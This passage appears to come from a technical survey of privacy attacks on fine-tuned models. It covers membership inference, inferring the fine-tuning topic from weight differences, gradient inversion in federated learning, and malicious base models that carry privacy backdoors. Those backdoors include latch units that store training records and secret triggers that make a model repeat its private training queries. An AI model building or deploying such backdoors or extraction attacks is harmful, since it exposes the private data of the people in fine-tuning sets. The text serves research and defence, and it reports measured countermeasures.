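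Ilić and colleagues found that models leaked much more about membership after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. On XSum, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 82.6% of members for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and 1.5% for one trained with LoRA. For Llama-2 the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. Mireshghallah and colleagues had found almost no difference between full fine-tuning and small adapters. Their weaker attack could have hidden a difference, but they also compared models that predicted new text about equally well. Ilić and colleagues instead compared models after the same number of epochs, and for the two larger models at the same learning rate, so their LoRA models may have leaked less partly because they had learned less. Ilić and colleagues also tested only one LoRA configuration.

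Shailesh K attacked a fine-tuned masked diffusion model, a newer kind of model that writes by filling in hidden words over several passes instead of predicting the next one. Dividing its loss by the base model's loss gave a slightly lower AUC than using the loss alone on all six kinds of text. A better attack measured the loss with 5%, 20%, 35% and 50% of the words hidden, and gave these and other measurements to a classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 27.4% of members on average if the classifier had learned from known members of the target's own training set, and 19.5% if it had learned from three shadow models. Shailesh K describes the shadow models' data as coming from unrelated domains, but that data included text from all six domains in the test, so the attack may do worse when the attacker has no similar text.

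### Using the wrong base model

An attacker may not know which base model a developer used, or may have only a relative of it. Ilić and colleagues tested EZ-MIA with several references against a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, using 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

| Reference model | AUC |
|---|---|
| The correct base model | 0.895 |
| The correct base model, fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text | 0.864 |
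| DistilGPT2, a much smaller relative | 0.789 |
| GPT-2 XL with random weights | 0.591 |

Using the smaller relative instead of the correct model reduced the attack's advantage over guessing (0.5) by about a quarter. A reference model trained on the wrong subject can weaken the attack even less. When Mireshghallah and colleagues replaced PubMed-BERT with the general-purpose BERT in their attack on ClinicalBERT, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.88, and the share of members found at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 79.2% to 71.5%.

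Ran and colleagues fine-tuned reference models on a different news collection and on text generated by the target model. These references helped several attacks, but generally less than the untouched base model did, and they weakened the best attack. Keeping the base model's name secret would therefore give a developer limited protection, and secrecy isn't possible for anyone who publishes a LoRA file for others to use.

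### Members that differ from non-members

Attacks on pretraining data have been much less successful than attacks on fine-tuning data. According to Ilić and colleagues, this is because pretraining makes few passes over enormous datasets, so a single text leaves a weak trace. Fine-tuning makes several passes over a small dataset.

Some studies nevertheless reported that attacks worked well on pretraining data, and Ran and colleagues summarise why others no longer trust those results. Developers rarely publish their training text, so researchers treated text from before a model's cut-off date as members and later text as non-members. The two groups differ in their subjects and in the names and events they mention, so a classifier can separate them with high accuracy without access to the model. When researchers drew both groups from the same source, the attacks' performance fell to nearly random.

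This problem appears in the study of clinical notes. The loss alone gave an AUC of 0.66 when the non-members came from the same set of hospital records as the members, and 0.81 when they came from a different collection of medical notes. The model under attack was the same in both tests, so the extra 0.15 comes from differences between the two collections.

In the same study, the researchers also attacked a version of ClinicalBERT trained on notes that each began with the patient's name. The AUC of the loss alone fell to 0.56, because names are hard to predict and raise the loss on members. The AUC with a reference model rose to 0.96. This looks like the case of record B, in which a hard record becomes easier, but the non-members had no names at the start, so the AUC may be high partly because the model had learned to expect a name there. A test on unseen notes that begin with names would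 separate the two explanations.

Fine-tuning studies can avoid this mistake because the researchers choose the training records. Ran et al. and Ilić et al. drew members and non-members from the same datasets, so a difference in date or subject is unlikely to explain their results. A real attacker has no such balanced test and must choose a threshold for records that may differ from the private data in subject and date.

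### Finding public substitutes for the private data

Membership inference needs a candidate record. An attacker without one can still use the difference between the base model's weights and the fine-tuned ones. In small networks, researchers have recovered images from such differences by adjusting the pixels gradually. Text consists of separate tokens, so the attacker can't adjust it in the same way. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, therefore search existing public text for documents that would have changed the weights in a similar way:

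1. Collect public documents and label each with the fine-tuned model's own answer.
2. Compute how a training step on each document would change the last layer of the base model, and of several artificial checkpoints made by mixing the base and fine-tuned weights in different proportions.
3. Compress these changes to 4,096 numbers each with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between them.
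4. Choose documents one at a time so that their combined change points towards the fine-tuned weights.

The last step has to evaluate the documents together. Suppose fine-tuning moved two weights by equal amounts, in the direction (1, 1). Two documents that would move them by (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.1) each match that direction better than a third that would move them by (0, 0.9). But the first two add up to (2, 0.3), which mostly moves the first weight, while the first and third add up to (1, 1.1), which is almost exactly the right direction.

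In the main experiment, the private data were 10,000 AG News articles and the public documents were 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Morris and colleagues chose 1,000 of the passages, trained a new copy of GPT-2 medium on them and tested how well it sorted news into four subjects. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages with the same kind of labels and 88% for one trained on the real articles. When they chose each passage separately, without considering the combination, accuracy was only 48%.

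On other tasks, the chosen text fell further short of the real data. On 14 categories of encyclopedia article, the chosen passages gave 60% accuracy, compared with 40% for random passages and 88% for the real data. On film reviews, where guessing is right half the time, the figures were 64%, 55% and 81%. When the method chose ordinary web text for fine-tuning Llama models, the larger model reached a perplexity of 2.3, compared with 3.3 for random text and 2.0 for the real data. The smaller model reached 2.61, only slightly better than the 2.63 from choosing the text with the lowest perplexity.

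These documents are substitutes, so the attack can succeed without finding any private records. In the AG News experiment it couldn't have found any, since the public passages came from Wikipedia. The chosen passages were only slightly more similar to the real articles than random passages were. On a measure of distance between sets of texts, the chosen passages scored 1.07 and random ones 1.11, while 1,000 of the real articles would have scored 0.685. The attack mainly threatens a company that wants to keep competitors from copying its model, and does much less harm to the people described in the data.

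That could change if the public text also contains the private records. Morris and colleagues mixed the real articles into the pool in varying proportions. The larger their share, the more accurate the new model became and the more the chosen set resembled the real one. The researchers suggest that an attacker might be able to find the real articles this way. However, a random selection would also include more real articles as their share of the pool grew, and the researchers report only accuracy and overall similarity, not how many real articles the method selected.

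### What the differences reveal about the subject

Other researchers compare a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version to find out what the fine-tuning was about. They mostly want to help auditors discover hidden behaviour, but an outsider could use the same methods to learn that a company has trained on, say, documents about one particular drug.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare a fine-tuned model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads a text, with those of its base model. They gave both models 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, subtracted the base model's activations at the first five tokens from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences. Existing methods can translate such an average into the words it most resembles. For a model trained on false facts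 about baking cakes, one of those words was "Culinary". Adding a multiple of the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes makes its output resemble the fine-tuning data.

They tested 33 fine-tuned models, built on base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model's training was for. It identified the general purpose in 91% of cases with the activation differences and five questions to the models, and in 39% without the differences, even with 50 questions. It accurately described specific details in 30% of cases with the differences and 1% without.

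The activation differences show what a model has learned, which doesn't always appear in its training data. One of the models was trained only on sequences of numbers, generated in a way that gave it a preference for cats. Its activation differences pointed to cats, although there was no mention of cats in the data.

The traces were strong because every training document shared a subject. When Minder and colleagues added one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning documents, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, on average the agent no longer identified the subject. The added text also made some models, especially a small Llama model, learn the intended facts less well. Training a model as a general chatbot left almost no readable trace, and training on a moderately broad field left a partial one.

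*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, August 2026) showed that mixing in other data hides less than this suggests. The method uses only logits, the raw scores a model gives every possible next token. At each position in about 1,000 web texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. On models trained on the cake-baking documents, this produced more relevant words than activation differences at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. An agent that saw the words also described the training better. This comparison covers only one subject and one small model, Qwen3 1.7B.

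A variant of the method groups tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on documents about both cakes and computer code, one group contained baking words and another contained coding words. A third, made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, matched the headings in the training documents, so the method also revealed something about the format of the private text.

Kocher and colleagues also examined a version of Llama with 70 billion weights that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs and then to conceal them. The most frequent tokens included words related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matches a belief that certain AI systems prefer recipes with chocolate. Different web texts produced words related to different beliefs, and Spanish text produced words related to a belief about colour words. But Kocher and colleagues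 matched the words to a known list of beliefs. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" and would still have to find out what the related beliefs were.

Neither study recovers individual training records. Their results reveal the topic of the private text, as did the phrases about Middle East politics that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found. Record-level differential privacy doesn't hide that topic.

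### Pretraining data in a fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned model can also reveal data used to pretrain its base model. This matters when the base model isn't public, for example if a company pretrains on its own photographs and lets customers use only fine-tuned versions. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can query a fine-tuned model and wants to know whether a record was in the pretraining data.

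LiRA uses the probability that the model assigns to the record's correct label, but fine-tuning may have removed that label. A model pretrained to recognise 100 kinds of object and fine-tuned on breeds of cats and dogs has no output for "bicycle". It still returns a probability for every breed when given a picture of a bicycle, and those probabilities can differ slightly depending on whether the picture was in its pretraining data. Transfer Membership Inference (TMI) trains shadow models with and without the record, fine-tunes them all on data for the new task, and trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their full sets of probabilities. The attacker must know the model's design and training procedure and have data similar to that used in pretraining and fine-tuning.

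Abascal and colleagues tested this on image classifiers pretrained on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet and fine-tuned on other image datasets, and extended it to a public language model. They report that the pretraining data leaked even when pretraining helped little with the new task or when fine-tuning used differential privacy.

They explain why with the example of estimating a mean. Suppose an analyst has a large old dataset with a mean of 50 and a small new one with a mean of 60, and combines the means with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 to get 58. If one of 1,000 old records rises by 100, the old mean rises by 0.1 and the published result by 0.02. The weighting reduces the old record's influence but does not remove it, and a guarantee for the new records does not limit the influence that remains.

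The same gap affects people whose data are used in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Abascal and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes with an ε of 0.5, a strong guarantee, but starts from a base model trained on some of the same people's records. The guarantee is based on comparing fine-tuning with and without a person's record, and the base model was trained on that record in both cases. To protect these people, the base model's developer would also have to use differential privacy during pretraining.

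## Pretrained weights altered to capture fine-tuning data (2024–2026)

A malicious publisher of a base model can alter its weights so that when someone else fine-tunes it, the finished model retains more of their private data. Researchers call such an alteration a privacy backdoor. Once the victim releases the fine-tuned model, the publisher can inspect or query it. The publisher sees no gradients or checkpoints and does nothing while the victim trains.

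Even people looking for a well-known model can end up with an altered one. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *PreCurious* that anyone can publish models on sites such as Hugging Face. A developer might mistype a model's name, or a package manager might install a fake newer version. An attacker could also break into a genuine repository and replace the weights.

### A unit that stores one record

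Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that an altered model can store whole training records in its weights. Their attack uses the same division that lets a federated server recover a linear layer's input from its gradients. Take a ReLU unit, whose output is w·x + b when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Call the unit open for a record if the sum is positive. A record for which the unit is closed produces no gradient there and leaves its weights alone. If the unit is open for a single record x̂ in the batch, the training step changes it to

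w′ = w − s·x̂ and b′ = b − s

where s combines the learning rate, the batch size and the error. The attacker chose w and b, so he can subtract the new values from the old ones to get s·x̂ and s, and divide to recover x̂. Doing this on the finished model works only if no other record changes the unit during thousands of further steps.

The unit therefore has to close after one use. For any later record x, the sum becomes

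w′·x + b′ = (w·x + b) − s·(x̂·x + 1)

If the inputs have no negative entries, the last bracket is at least 1. A large positive s then makes the sum negative for every record, so the unit stays closed and its weights stop changing. Feng and Tramèr compare the unit to a latch, a circuit that holds a bit in computer memory.

Suppose records have two entries between 0 and 1, and the unit starts with weights (1, 1) and bias −1.5. The record (0.5, 0.6) gives −0.4 and leaves the unit closed. The record (0.9, 0.8) gives 0.2 and opens it. If s is 2, the new weights are (−0.8, −0.6) and the new bias is −3.5, so no record can open the unit again. The attacker subtracts the new values from the old ones, which gives (1.8, 1.6) for the weights and 2 for the bias, then divides the weight differences by the bias difference to recover (0.9, 0.8).

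For s to be positive, the loss must fall when the unit's output falls. The attacker therefore connects the unit to the model's output so strongly that the prediction for any record that opens it is almost arbitrary. With 100 classes, that prediction is wrong 99% of the time, and training then pushes the unit's output down. If the prediction is right, training opens the unit further, and the unit usually ends up storing an unreadable mixture of many records.

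One model can contain many such units, each set to open for different records. A unit should open for at least one record in the dataset but rarely for two in the same batch. With 10,000 records and batches of 64, a wide range of thresholds meets both conditions, so an attacker needs only a rough idea of the data to set them. In their experiments, Feng and Tramèr set the thresholds using the fine-tuning data itself, to simulate an attacker with similar public data.

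### How many records the attack recovered

Feng and Tramèr fine-tuned a small fully connected network with 64 of these units on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most of the reconstructions they show look identical to the originals. Transformers are harder to attack because they split text into tokens and images into patches, so separate units would store fragments of many different records. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed groups of units that open together for the successive parts of one record.

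They fine-tuned altered BERT models on TREC, a set of 5,452 short questions, and list 16 or 32 reconstructions per run. Most are close to a training question, such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?", sometimes with stray words at the end. Others mix several questions or match none. Even 32 perfect reconstructions would be less than 1% of the dataset. They also recovered recognisable grey pictures with uneven brightness from a vision transformer fine-tuned on photographs of objects.

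The attacker can influence, but not choose, which records the units capture. In the small network, setting a unit's weights to a particular picture made that unit store pictures with a similar background.

After fine-tuning, the original vision transformer classified 95.0% of new photographs correctly, and the altered one 82.6%. Part of the loss came from removing layers and features to make room for the backdoor. Units that failed to close could also ruin the whole model, and the published results come from runs where this did not happen. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could make up for the lost accuracy by starting from a larger model.

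They assumed that the victim fine-tunes all the weights with plain gradient descent. LoRA would freeze the weights in which the units store records, and they left that case to future work. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, rescales each weight's step separately, so the simple division would no longer recover the record.

An attacker who can only query the model has to infer the unit's weights from the model's outputs. Because the unit connects so strongly to the output layer, the outputs start to change sharply at the point where the unit opens. To find that point, the attacker varies one input entry while keeping the others at zero. For example, a unit with weight −0.8 and bias −3.5 opens when the entry falls below −4.375. Repeating this for every entry gives all the weights up to a common factor, which is enough to recover the stored record. Feng and Tramèr recovered a CIFAR-10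 image from a small network with fewer than 10,000 queries. The attack requires the service to accept impossible inputs, such as a pixel with a brightness of −4.375, and Feng and Tramèr did not extend it to transformers.

### Leakage under differential privacy

Feng and Tramèr also designed a unit that activates only for one record the attacker already has. If that record is in the fine-tuning data, almost all of its clipped gradient falls on the few weights attached to the unit, which no other record changes. The attacker queries the model with the record before and after fine-tuning and compares the raw scores. Without noise, this reveals with certainty whether the record was in the data. DP-SGD's noise obscures the change, but the record's contributions add up in the same weights, as in Cebere and colleagues' audits. Those audits inserted the gradients directly instead of producing them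 from a real record.

The test used a small image classifier with its lower layers frozen, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with a guaranteed ε of 1, 3, 5 or 8. The estimated leakage was 64% of the guaranteed ε at 1 and 72% or 73% at the other values. At ε = 8 that is about 5.8, so at some threshold the attack's true-positive rate is roughly 320 times its false-positive rate. Feng and Tramèr calculated these figures from the distribution of the noise instead of running the attack on many models. The calculation assumes that the whole gradient falls on the intended weights, but in their models the share was at least 97%, which lowers the estimates slightly. It also assumes that the model keeps predicting the same wrong class for the record, which the attacker can ensure only by also setting the final layer.

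This result limits the claim that DP-SGD's bounds are pessimistic against attackers who see only the final model. The bounds are often pessimistic when nobody has tampered with the starting weights, but a malicious publisher can choose the worst-case weights that would be a pessimistic assumption in an audit. A developer who accepts ε = 8 because known attacks on such models fail is therefore trusting the base model's publisher. The DP-SGD guarantee still holds, and a small ε still protects the data.

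### Making membership easier to detect

Other attacks aim only for membership inference, which needs no special units and hardly affects accuracy. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker has a list of candidate records before publishing the model. For CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, the attacker trains the base model to do badly on the candidates. Fine-tuning then lowers the loss sharply on candidates in the victim's data and much less on the others. Nasr and colleagues' active attack on federated learning used the same contrast, but repeatedly made the model do worse on the candidates during training.

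For language models, the opposite worked better. The attacker makes the base model memorise all the candidates. Fine-tuning then reinforces the candidates that are in the victim's data, while the model forgets the others. In both cases, the attacker also trains on ordinary data to keep the model useful. The table gives the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Unaltered base model | Altered base model |
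|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo, Wikipedia text with simple personal details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-Neo, Wikipedia text with varied personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| ClinicalBERT, hospital notes with invented diagnoses | 2.4% | 93.3% |

A victim would hardly notice from the model's performance that the pretrained weights had been altered. After fine-tuning, ImageNet accuracy was 74.8% with the altered weights and 75.0% with the original ones, and GPT-Neo's loss on new text was the same with both.

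The language results probably overstate the risk to ordinary text, because the targets were canaries and Wen and colleagues inserted each one ten times in the GPT-Neo experiments. However, the attack also found 66.4% of canaries of the same kind that were not on the attacker's list (the paper prints this as 0.664%), so the attacker doesn't need an exact list in advance.

*PreCurious* replaces the list with a collection of similar data. How the attacker uses this data depends on how the victim decides when to stop training. If the victim trains for a fixed number of epochs, the attacker first trains the base model on the similar data. The model then has few general patterns left to learn during fine-tuning and soon starts memorising individual records. If the victim stops when the model reaches a certain quality, the attacker weakens the model so that it needs more passes through the private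 data to reach that quality. The attacker can also use the model's documentation to recommend settings that suit the attack.

Liu and colleagues tested the first approach on GPT-2, mostly with adapters and 20 epochs of fine-tuning. They compared it with an attacker who had the same data but an unaltered base model. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, altering the model raised the share of members found from 0.3% to 2.4% on Enron emails, from 0.5% to 68.3% on medical papers and from 2.6% to 92.8% on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. With full fine-tuning, the attack on the unaltered model already found far more members, and the proportional gains were much smaller. On the Penn Treebank, for example, the share rose from 64.2% to 99.4%.

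The false-positive rates are less precise than they look. The reported percentages fit test sets of about 670 emails and 350 newspaper texts, split equally between members and non-members. With so few non-members, a rate of 0.01% can only mean that the attack labelled no non-members as members. The attack also depends on a reference model, and the altered base model works well as one. In a test that used only the fine-tuned model's loss, the alteration raised the AUC on Enron from 0.550 to at most 0.556.

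Liu and colleagues also report that three email addresses became extractable from a model fine-tuned with ε = 0.05, when the attacker had a copy of the private emails with the addresses masked. At that ε, one record can raise the probability of any outcome by only about 5%, apart from δ. If the guarantee held, the result must come mainly from the masked copy, from addresses that appear in many emails, or from the approximate formula used to judge whether an address was extractable. The result is weak evidence against differential privacy, but it supports their warning that masked text can help an attacker.

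### Extracting queries with a trigger

In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used ordinary text queries to recover most of a private dataset from a language model, whereas membership attacks only confirm guesses and the storing units recover only a few records. The attack targeted the questions and instructions that users or staff had written. These may contain private details and are harder to replace than the answers, which an attacker can easily regenerate with another model.

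Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it to respond to a secret instruction, the trigger, which specifies an opening word. The model learns to repeat a query from its training data that starts with that word, or to refuse if it has seen none. The victim then fine-tunes the model on private queries and answers. Common training software computes the loss on both by default, so the model also learns to predict the queries. A chat service normally doesn't expose what the model has learned about them, because it returns only text in the assistant's role. The trigger makes the model reproduce, in the assistant's role, what it has learned about users' text. This connection survives fine-tuning, so the output shifts from the attacker's old queries to the victim's.

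Zhang and colleagues measured this shift for queries starting with "Please" by comparing the model's next words after the trigger with the next words it had learned for users' queries. The divergence between the two distributions was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

They tested four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned for five epochs on 5,000 general or financial queries. Fewer than 0.3% of these queries appeared in the attacker's own data. When the attacker had to guess the opening words from public datasets, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word. This rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with it. In a smaller test on one model with 7 billion weights, the attack recovered about 40% with the backdoor and less than 10% without it.

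These figures need some qualification:

- The attacker generated 2,000 outputs for each opening word in the practical test, and 200 outputs for every private query in the ideal one.
- As in More and colleagues' extraction tests, wrong outputs don't count against the attack. Repeated outputs are more likely to be genuine, but the attacker can't check them directly.
- The public list of opening words included words from Dolly, one of the two test datasets. Words from the other two sources alone would still have covered much of it, since their 30 most common ones begin 63.6% of Dolly's queries.

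The method is more clearly limited when the targets are random strings. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that it recovered none of the API keys and similar secrets they planted.

### Whether the victim's own training removes the backdoor

The alteration usually survives when victims fine-tune the model on their own data. Wen and colleagues' attack identified slightly fewer members as fine-tuning went on, but the rate was still high after 20,000 steps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, more epochs generally made extraction more accurate, because the model learned the private queries better. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a different kind of backdoor, which makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task cut the backdoor's success rate to about 40%.

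Testing the base model before use is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues ran a membership attack on base models before any fine-tuning, and on Enron the altered models were no easier to attack than the original. A victim could also ask a model to repeat its training queries. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a rephrased trigger produced closer matches from the altered model than from a clean one, but the difference disappeared when they trained the model with a nonsense phrase as the trigger.

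The attacker has to find models built on the altered one. Developers often name their base model. For cases where they don't, Zhang and colleagues added a second trigger with a fixed reply. The fine-tuned models gave that reply 99% of the time in one case and 81% in another.

All these results come from experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models they had altered themselves. The experiments show what a malicious publisher could achieve, but they don't measure how often anyone attempts such an attack.

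### Defences that researchers measured

The next table shows attacks on altered base models with and without each defence. "Best match" is the output, out of ten, that reproduces the most of a private query, starting from its first word.

| Defence | Measure | Without it | With it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the loss only on answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Best match | 63.5% | 14.3% | Not reported |
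| DP-SGD with ε = 4 (Zhang and colleagues) | Best match | 83.0% | 3.0% | Accuracy on maths problems falls from 14.0% to 1.2% |
| LoRA (Zhang and colleagues) | Best match | 81.5% | 72.0% | Not reported |
| DP-SGD with ε = 1 (Liu and colleagues) | Members found, no false accusations | 92.8% | 0.9% | Perplexity rises from 23.2 to 25.9 |
| LoRA (Wen and colleagues) | Members found at 1% false positives | 87.4% | 32.6% | Loss on new text rises from 3.19 to 3.38 |
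| LoRA on a base model rounded to 4 bits (Wen and colleagues) | Members found at 1% false positives | 87.4% | 4.9% | Loss rises from 3.19 to 3.43 |
| Round the finished model to 4 bits (Wen and colleagues) | Members found at 1% false positives | 87.4% | 15.0% | Loss rises from 3.19 to 3.58 |
| Return only the five highest probabilities (Wen and colleagues) | Members found at 1% false positives | 87.4% | 44.8% | Users get fewer probabilities |

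The simplest defence against the trigger attack is to compute the loss only on the answers. This brought the best match below the 27.4% that the same instruction got from an unaltered model fine-tuned in the usual way. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that no defence they examined was satisfactory, and they treat this result as an explanation of why the attack works. The defence does not protect other kinds of private text, such as hospital notes, where the model has to learn the whole document.

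LoRA does not reliably protect against these attacks. It weakened Wen and colleagues' attack, perhaps partly because the models fine-tuned with LoRA learned less, but it barely affected the trigger attack. *PreCurious* worked about as well with LoRA as with adapters. Neither rounding weights to 8 bits nor adding 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests to the fine-tuning data weakened the trigger attack. With the added examples, Llama refused the trigger more often, but the attacker could request more outputs and discard the refusals.

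DP-SGD worked in every test here that used a small ε. The loss in model performance varied widely and was smallest in the *PreCurious* test, where the attacker had already trained the base model on similar text. DP-SGD also stopped Li and colleagues' attack, which hides in the code supplied with a model, but such code could turn DP-SGD off.

Wen and colleagues recommend that publishers provide checksums, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. A developer can use them to detect a tampered copy of a well-known model. Checksums do not protect the developer if the original publisher is the attacker, as in the scenario that Zhang and colleagues study.

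## Recovering text from the averaged updates of language models (2021–2026)

Hospitals or law firms that fine-tune a language model together by federated learning share updates throughout training, so they reveal more than a developer who releases only the finished model. By 2020 researchers could reconstruct photographs from such updates, but text was much harder to recover.

Gradient matching works for pixels because they can change gradually, but there is nothing halfway between the tokens "cat" and "dog". *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes how attackers instead adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and then replace each one with a matching real token. This can produce the right words in the wrong order. Mistakes also matter more in text than in images, because one wrong digit makes a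 phone number useless, while a photograph with a few wrong pixels is still recognisable.

Early attacks worked only on small amounts of text. TAG (2021) gave more weight to matching the gradients of layers near the input. LAMP (2022) alternated between adjusting embeddings and changing the text itself, using a language model to score how naturally each version read. FILM (2022) took the batch's words from the embedding layer's nonzero rows and used a language model to put them in order. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) re-ran LAMP on short film reviews with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. LAMP's ROUGE-1 score, which measures the overlap in words between two texts on a scale of 0 to 100, was 81.8 on a single review and 12.6 on a batch of eight.

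### Testing every token against the gradient

*DAGER* (2024) turned the discreteness of text into an advantage. A model has a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can test every token in it. The test uses the first attention layer, where the model begins to combine information from different tokens. Let Z be a table with one row for each token in the batch, containing its embedding. Each row has d numbers, and d is called the model's hidden dimension. The layer multiplies Z by a matrix of weights W to get Q = ZW, and the gradient is

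∂ℓ/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂ℓ/∂Q

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch, like the mixtures of records that a linear layer leaks. If the batch has fewer than d tokens, these columns span only part of the d-dimensional space. The embeddings of the batch's tokens normally lie in that part, and any other embedding almost certainly lies outside it.

Suppose d is 3 and the batch contains two tokens with embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In every weighted sum of these two, the third number equals the first plus the second. A candidate token with embedding (1, 1, 0) fails this test, so it wasn't in the batch. But if the batch also contains a token with embedding (1, 1, 0), weighted sums of the three can produce any point in the space. Every token in the vocabulary then passes, so the test can't rule any of them out.

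*DAGER* first tests every token at every position, then uses the second attention layer to put the tokens in order. In models such as GPT-2, which process text from left to right, the second layer's input at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The attacker can therefore extend each possible beginning one token at a time and keep the versions that pass the same test on the second layer's gradient. The search is much larger for BERT, which uses the words on both sides of each token. In tests on GPT-2, Llama-2 and BERT, the attack recovered batches of up to 128 sequences almost perfectly, without prior knowledge of the text.

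The total number of tokens limits how much text can be recovered, and the limit equals the model's hidden dimension. A model with a hidden dimension of 768 reaches it with 48 sentences of 16 tokens, and one with a hidden dimension of 4,096 reaches it with 256 such sentences. Larger models therefore expose larger batches. When updates from several participants are averaged, all their tokens count toward the limit, so the average exceeds it much sooner than one participant's update does.

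Li and Li's own attack, SOMP, keeps working closer to this limit. It scores how well each token fits the gradient in each of the attention layer's parallel parts, called heads, instead of simply accepting or rejecting the token. It then builds candidate sentences from the best tokens and computes the gradient each would produce. It selects the sentence whose gradient best matches the observed one, subtracts that sentence's estimated contribution, and repeats the selection on what remains.

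With GPT-J, SOMP scored 73.5 and DAGER scored 39.2 on a batch of eight long film reviews. On a batch of 16, they scored 76.4 and 31.6. Li and Li call this measure ROUGE-L, which rewards words in the right order, but their appendix labels the same figures for the batch of eight as ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, so one of the labels is probably wrong. The recovered reviews contained errors, such as missing or repeated words.

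### Recovering other participants' sentences

These attacks start from the update that a server receives. In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, showed that an ordinary participant can recover other participants' sentences from the joint model. The participant follows the protocol and does the following:

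1. Subtract the new joint model from the old one and divide by the learning rate, which gives the average gradient. Then remove your own contribution. If four participants have an average of 5 in one entry and yours is 2, the average of the other three is (4 × 5 − 2) / 3 = 6.
2. List the tokens that the others used, from the nonzero rows of the embedding gradient.
3. Build candidate sentences from these tokens, one token at a time, and keep the most promising.
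4. Compute the gradient that each candidate would produce, and check whether it is present in the others' average.
5. Subtract the gradients of the confirmed sentences from the average and return to step 2. Stop when a pass confirms no new sentence.

Step 3 combines a language model's score for how natural the sentence is with evidence from the gradient of the output layer, which has a row of weights for each possible next token. The gradient of the row for "asthma" contains the model's internal states just before that word appeared in the private text. If the attacker feeds in "the patient has" and the resulting state points in a similar direction, "asthma" is a likely next word. In a test where the full attack recovered 100 sentences, it recovered 48 without the language model's score and none without the gradient evidence.

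Step 4 compares gradients token by token. If the average covers ten sentences of equal length, the averaged gradient for a word that occurs only in the candidate sentence should be about a tenth of the gradient the attacker computes for that word. A word that also occurs in other sentences usually won't match, because its averaged gradient includes their contributions too. The attacker accepts a sentence if at least three of its tokens match at nearly the same scale and one of them is near the end. The attacker then subtracts the sentence's gradient from the average, which removes its contribution to the words it shares with other sentences, so those words may match on the next pass.

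The attack can exceed DAGER's limit because the embedding gradient has a separate row for each token, however many tokens the batch contains. Step 4 also uses the first feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. In the models tested, this layer receives each token before attention has mixed it with its neighbours, so the attacker can calculate the layer's values for every token and solve for each token's share of the gradient. This requires the number of distinct tokens to be no greater than the layer's width, which exceeds the hidden dimension.

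Shrikanth and colleagues tested their attack on two Pythia models and GPT-J, using film reviews, Enron emails and medical text. In the main experiments, 4 to 32 participants each contributed 8 to 128 sentences of at most 8 or 16 tokens. When the averaged update covered four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly, and every sentence it accepted was genuine. Among the main settings, only GPT-J with 16 participants and 64 sentences each has exactly that ratio. If the 80.2% comes from that setting, the attacker recovered 821 of 1,024 sentences.

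In a smaller test with four participants and 128 film reviews, the first pass confirmed 51 reviews and seven more passes added 49. The attack also recovered names, phone numbers and a home address from 128 Enron sentences. The two smallest settings took between half a minute and 19 minutes on one graphics processor.

Recovery falls as the average covers more text. With 512 film reviews of 8 tokens each, a total of more than five times the hidden dimension, the attack recovered about 42%. Recovery was similar whether the reviews came from many participants or from larger batches. In the largest settings, the attack recovered almost nothing.

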